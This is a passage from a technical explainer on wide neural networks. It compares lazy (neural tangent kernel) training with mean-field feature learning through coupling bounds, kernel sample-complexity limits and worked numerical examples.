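is much smaller than 1, with all quantities taken at the start. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so if the initial output is zero, the criterion falls as 1/α.

For the two-layer tanh network with one training example and label 1, the criterion is about 1.7/(α√m). A network of 100 neurons with α = 10 is therefore as lazy as one of 10,000 neurons with α = 1. Arora and colleagues multiply the output by 0.05 to suppress the random initial function, which makes the criterion 20 times larger. Offsetting that increase takes 400 times the width.

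Chizat and colleagues also bound the gap between the model and its linearisation. For squared loss, the bound falls as 1/α and grows as the square of the training time. If the tangent kernel matrix on the training inputs is invertible, the gap stays of order 1/α however long training lasts.

### How far one neuron moves

Suppose gradient flow trains the network f(x) = s Σᵣ aᵣ tanh(wᵣ·x) from a symmetric initialization on one input x of length one with label y = 0.5. Neuron r then moves at speed s·|f − y|·tanh′(wᵣ·x).

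With s = 1/√m, the tangent kernel at the training input is about 0.46, so the error decays in a time of order one. Each neuron moves at most at speed 0.5/√m during that time. A neuron that starts at wᵣ·x = 0 moves about 1.08/√m, or 0.011 at width 10,000 and 0.0011 at width one million.

With s = 1/m, the speed is lower, at most 0.5/m. The tangent kernel is also smaller, 0.46/m, so training takes about m times as long, and the two factors of m cancel in the distance a neuron moves. In the limit of infinite width, the neuron that starts at zero moves by 0.96, about the size of a typical starting value of wᵣ·x. By the end of training the tangent kernel has fallen by about 43 percent. To offset the slow training, the step size is usually multiplied by m, and training time below is in those units.

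The factor 1/m equals the usual 1/√m multiplied by α = 1/√m, which explains why the lazy-training criterion stops falling with width. For a general factor s, Chizat and colleagues bound the criterion by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(ms). Any factor for which ms grows without limit therefore leads to the kernel regime as width increases, though the approach can be slow. With s = m^(−0.9), ms is about 2.5 at width 10,000 and 4 at width one million.

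"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" compares the two scalings on data generated by a network of three ReLU neurons in 100 dimensions. Wide networks generalised poorly with 1/√m, while the test error stayed close to zero with 1/m. The paper also reports training the image classifier VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 at fixed width, with the scale α raised in steps from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy dropped and then levelled off as α increased. A widened and fully lazy VGG-11 reached 61.7 percent on test images, against 89.7 percent for the ordinary version. But the lazy network had fitted only 61 percent of its training images, so part of this gap comes from slow training rather than the fixed features.

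### The mean-field limit and its coupling bounds

With the factor 1/m, the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the weight vectors are distributed. As the width grows, this distribution follows a deterministic equation in which each neuron moves according to the current distribution. This mean-field limit replaces the kernel predictor as the reference for a finite network, and its features change during training.

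A coupling bound now compares m real neurons with m ideal ones. Each ideal neuron starts at the same weights as its real partner and moves as it would in an infinitely wide network. Let Δᵣ be the displacement between partners. To first order, three things change it:

- The neuron's own surroundings can amplify Δᵣ, as when two nearby balls roll off a ridge and separate.
- The displacements of the other neurons act on it through an interaction term, which on its own only shrinks the total squared displacement.
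- The finite sample of neurons adds a new error of order 1/√m at every moment.

The standard bound on the squared gap between the two networks comes from Grönwall's inequality, under the assumption that amplification is always at its maximum rate. For a network with m neurons at training time t, the bound is of order e^(Lt)/m for some constant L. With L = 1 and the other constants set to one, keeping the bound below 0.01 requires 2.2 million neurons at t = 10 and 49 billion at t = 20.

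Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replaced the exponential by a polynomial for some targets. A simplified version of their main example shows how. Suppose the labels depend on the input only through its component along one hidden direction, and let q be a neuron's overlap with that direction. For these targets q grows roughly as dq/dt = q^(k−1), where k is a number explained below. A small displacement δ of the neuron then grows as dδ/dt = (k−1)q^(k−2)δ. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

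δ(t)/δ(0) = (q(t)/q(0))^(k−1).

In 100 dimensions, a random neuron starts with an overlap of about 0.1. For k = 4, it takes a time of about 50 to reach an overlap of 1, and displacements grow by a factor of 1,000 along the way. Grönwall's inequality with L = 1 would allow a factor of e^50, or 5 × 10²¹. This bound is loose because the neuron is unstable only during the short time when it moves fast.

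The full theorem bounds the squared gap by a polynomial in the dimension and the training time, divided by the smaller of the width and the sample size. It relies on the strong assumptions that the target is a combination of finitely many neurons of the network's own type, with a particular symmetry, and that neurons close to one of these are pulled towards it. In the one-direction example, the required width is d^(13k), which is 10⁵² for d = 10 and k = 4.

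Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on time, under a condition on how fast the infinitely wide network learns. They showed that the amplification rate is at most C√Lₜ, where C is a constant and Lₜ is the infinitely wide network's excess loss at time t. The total amplification is then at most e^(CS), where S is the integral of √Lₜ over all time. A similar quantity, the accumulated training error, limited the gap between two kernel predictors.

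Even when S is finite, the weights of the real and ideal networks can keep drifting apart because sampling errors accumulate. Their outputs still stay close because the interaction term damps displacements that affect the output, and the displacements it leaves undamped hardly change the output. The proof uses this argument up to a time of order m^(1/6). By then both networks are close to the target, and since neither loss can rise, they stay close to it and therefore to each other.

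If Lₜ falls as t^(−c) with c above 2, the squared gap is at most of order m^(−c/6) at all times, or 1/m once c reaches 6. For c = 3, cutting the bound tenfold takes a hundred times the width. The constants are very large. For example, the bound contains a factor of e^50 when c = 6 and the smoothness constant and start-up time are both one. The decay condition also holds only if an infinitely wide network can represent the target exactly, a restriction the kernel theorem does not have.

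| Result | Reference predictor | Squared gap | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | kernel gradient descent | d(ηT)⁴/m | time below about n/log n |
| Grönwall's inequality | mean-field limit | e^(Lt)/m | smooth activation |
| Glasgow and colleagues | mean-field limit | polynomial in d and t, over min(m, n) | finitely many target neurons, stability, symmetry |
| Glasgow and Bruna | mean-field limit | m^(−min(1, c/6)) at all times | loss falls faster than t^(−2) |

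The mean-field results in the table that go beyond Grönwall's inequality are for networks with one hidden layer. A deep network cannot have the factor 1/m in every layer, because a sum of m random terms divided by m is of order 1/√m, so the signal would shrink at each layer. The maximal update parameterisation of Yang and Hu (2021) instead starts hidden weights at size 1/√m and only the output weights at size 1/m. The derivative of the output with respect to one neuron in the last hidden layer is then of order 1/m, so a gradient step changes the neuron's incoming weights by an amount of order η/m times the incoming activations. Summing over the m activations gives a change of order η in the neuron's input, whatever the width. In the kernel scaling, this change is of order 1/√m. With one hidden layer, the maximal update limit is the same as the mean-field limit.

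### A target that a fixed kernel learns slowly

Whether feature learning helps depends on the target. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied how many samples a kernel method needs when inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. Their results cover every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, including the limiting tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth.

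Let the target be x₁³ − 3x₁, a cubic function of one coordinate, with a small correction to the linear term that makes it uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree two or less.

1. A kernel predictor trained on n inputs is a weighted sum of the n functions K(xᵢ, ·). The labels affect only the weights in this sum.
2. On the sphere, the functions that are purely of degree three form a space of dimension d(d+1)(d+2)/6 − d. For d = 100 that is 171,600. The degree-three parts of the n kernel functions span at most n of these dimensions.
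3. Neither the kernel nor the distribution of inputs favours any direction. So on average over the random inputs, the n functions capture at most a fraction n/171,600 of the target's variance, and this holds for a cubic along any direction.

With 10,000 training examples, the best possible kernel predictor therefore explains at most 5.8 percent of the variance on average. Early stopping, ridge penalties and deeper kernels don't change this limit. The limit also applies to a wide network if a coupling theorem guarantees that the network stays close to such a predictor.

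Ghorbani and colleagues prove a sharper version that holds with high probability for each fixed target as d grows. If n is at most d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some small δ > 0, no kernel method of this type does better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ.

Ghorbani and colleagues use a single neuron σ(w·x) as their example target. It is easier to learn for a network that can move its neurons, because the target has only one unknown direction, w, described by d numbers. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on a one-neuron network finds w efficiently, while the error of the linearised models does not vanish unless their width or sample size grows faster than every fixed power of d.

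The argument assumes that the inputs fill all d dimensions evenly and that the target has a substantial high-degree part. If the inputs lie near a subspace of much lower dimension, the kernel may need far fewer samples. In the one-neuron example, the network also has exactly the right form for the target, which is not guaranteed in practice.

Proving an advantage is harder for a wide network trained from a random start. Glasgow and colleagues prove one for targets that are a polynomial of a single direction. The number k that controlled the overlap is the degree of the polynomial's lowest nonzero term when it is written in Hermite polynomials (the natural basis for Gaussian inputs). Their theorem requires d^(11k) samples for the network, whereas a kernel method needs roughly d^p for a polynomial of degree p. With k = 4, the theorem therefore shows an advantage only for polynomials of degree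 above 44. The factor of 11 is probably an artifact of the proof, but the theorem does not establish an advantage for the cubic.

### Wide networks that gain nothing over random features

In *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, E, Ma and Wu (2019) found a scaling in which training the hidden layer makes almost no difference. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network whose output is an unscaled sum over m neurons, with output weights that start at ±β. The output weights contribute a term of order m to the tangent kernel, and the hidden weights contribute one of order mβ². When β = 1/√m, the hidden layer's share is about 1/m of the total, so a wide network behaves almost as if its hidden weights were frozen.

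They prove that, at every input and every training time, such a network differs from the frozen model by at most a constant times

(1/λ)(1/√m + β + √m·β³),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the frozen model's kernel matrix divided by n. The bound vanishes as the width grows if β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). But λ is at most 1/n, so for a thousand examples and β = 1/√m the bound only drops below 0.1 at widths above 10⁸. The theorem itself requires a width of at least order n⁶.

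E and colleagues then use the fact that the frozen model's predictions always lie in the span of n + 1 functions that do not depend on the labels. They show that, for any training set, there is a target that a two-layer network could represent with moderate weights but on which the frozen model's error is at least a constant times 1/(d·n^(1/d)), whenever training stops. In ten dimensions, halving this error takes about a thousand times as much data. A suitably penalised two-layer network has an error of order 1/√n on the same class of targets, so halving it takes four times as much data.

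This comparison is not fully direct. The lower bound holds for the worst target, which may depend on the training inputs. The upper bound applies to the minimiser of a penalised loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches it.

### Where the kernel does as well

For many targets, a fixed kernel is close to optimal. Ghorbani and colleagues show that kernel ridge regression attains their lower bound. With somewhat more than d^ℓ samples, it fully learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ, even when the penalty is so small that the predictor nearly fits every label.

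If that part of the target is an arbitrary polynomial, no method can do much better than the kernel. A general quadratic form in 100 dimensions has 5,050 coefficients, and learning them takes about that many examples whether or not the network's features change. The kernel does worse than methods that learn features when the target has high degree but few unknowns, as with a cubic along one direction.

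Real targets may mix the two kinds. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) studies polynomials with a dense low-degree part and a sparse high-degree part, and proves that gradient-based training of a full two-layer network learns both, partly through the tangent kernel. A kernel method alone would need about d^k samples for a target of degree k.

The kernel regime is also a useful baseline. It guarantees wide networks the kernel method's learning rates, and it gives any claim about feature learning a precise number to improve on, such as the d³ samples for the cubic. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses it this way to explain how models can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. The last chapter discusses the limits of the approach, explaining that infinite width does not force lazy training and that other infinite-width limits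 can outperform the lazy one.

### Whether hidden features really stay fixed

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the standard conclusions that, in the kernel regime, the hidden representation does not change during training and the kernel becomes useless in very deep networks.

St-Arnaud and colleagues first object to how change is measured. In the kernel regime each hidden activation changes by about 1/√m, but the vector of all m changes has length of order one. They argue that this total movement should count as learning, and they prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden representations changes during training.

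Both views can be right, because they concern different quantities. The inner product of two hidden representations is of order m at the start, and training changes it by at most order √m, which is large in absolute terms. The tangent kernel contains this inner product divided by m, so the change there is at most of order 1/√m. The kernel predictor is unaffected in the limit, even though the representation has moved. Their argument also fixes the width of the last hidden layer while the other layers grow, a case the kernel theorems do not cover.

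Their measurements are harder to interpret. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a text dataset, at widths of 10,000 and 30,000. The length of the change in the last hidden layer's activations rose from 4.9 at the smaller width to 10.6 at the larger, though it should stay about constant in the kernel regime. The largest change in any one activation also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, although the paper describes single-neuron changes as vanishing. With only two widths to compare, these networks probably had not reached the kernel regime.

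Testing whether a network's learned features are useful is stricter than testing whether they move during training. Yang and Hu found that word representations from the kernel limit were nearly useless for completing analogies, while those from the maximal update limit did much better. St-Arnaud and colleagues reply that this analysis used a single hidden layer, where different words start with unrelated representations. With two ReLU layers, any two words start with a correlation of about 0.32, but this correlation is the same for every pair, so it gives no initial information about which words are related.

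The second objection is about depth. For inputs on the sphere, the limiting ReLU kernel, scaled to equal 1 on the diagonal, tends to 1/4 for every pair of distinct inputs as the number of layers grows. Inserting this into kernel least squares gives the same prediction at every new input,

(y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 3),

which is essentially the average label. The kernel still fits the training data but ignores where a new input lies.

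St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the collapse is avoidable if depth and stopping time depend on the data. Training has to stop well before the network fits the slowest direction. The depth must be at most of order 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two most similar training inputs after the first layer. If ρ = 0.99, the limit is about ten layers. The networks must also be much wider than they are deep, since otherwise the kernel is random. For a billion random inputs in 128 dimensions, they estimate that 1/√(1 − ρ) is about 1.4, so only shallow networks meet the depth limit on such data.
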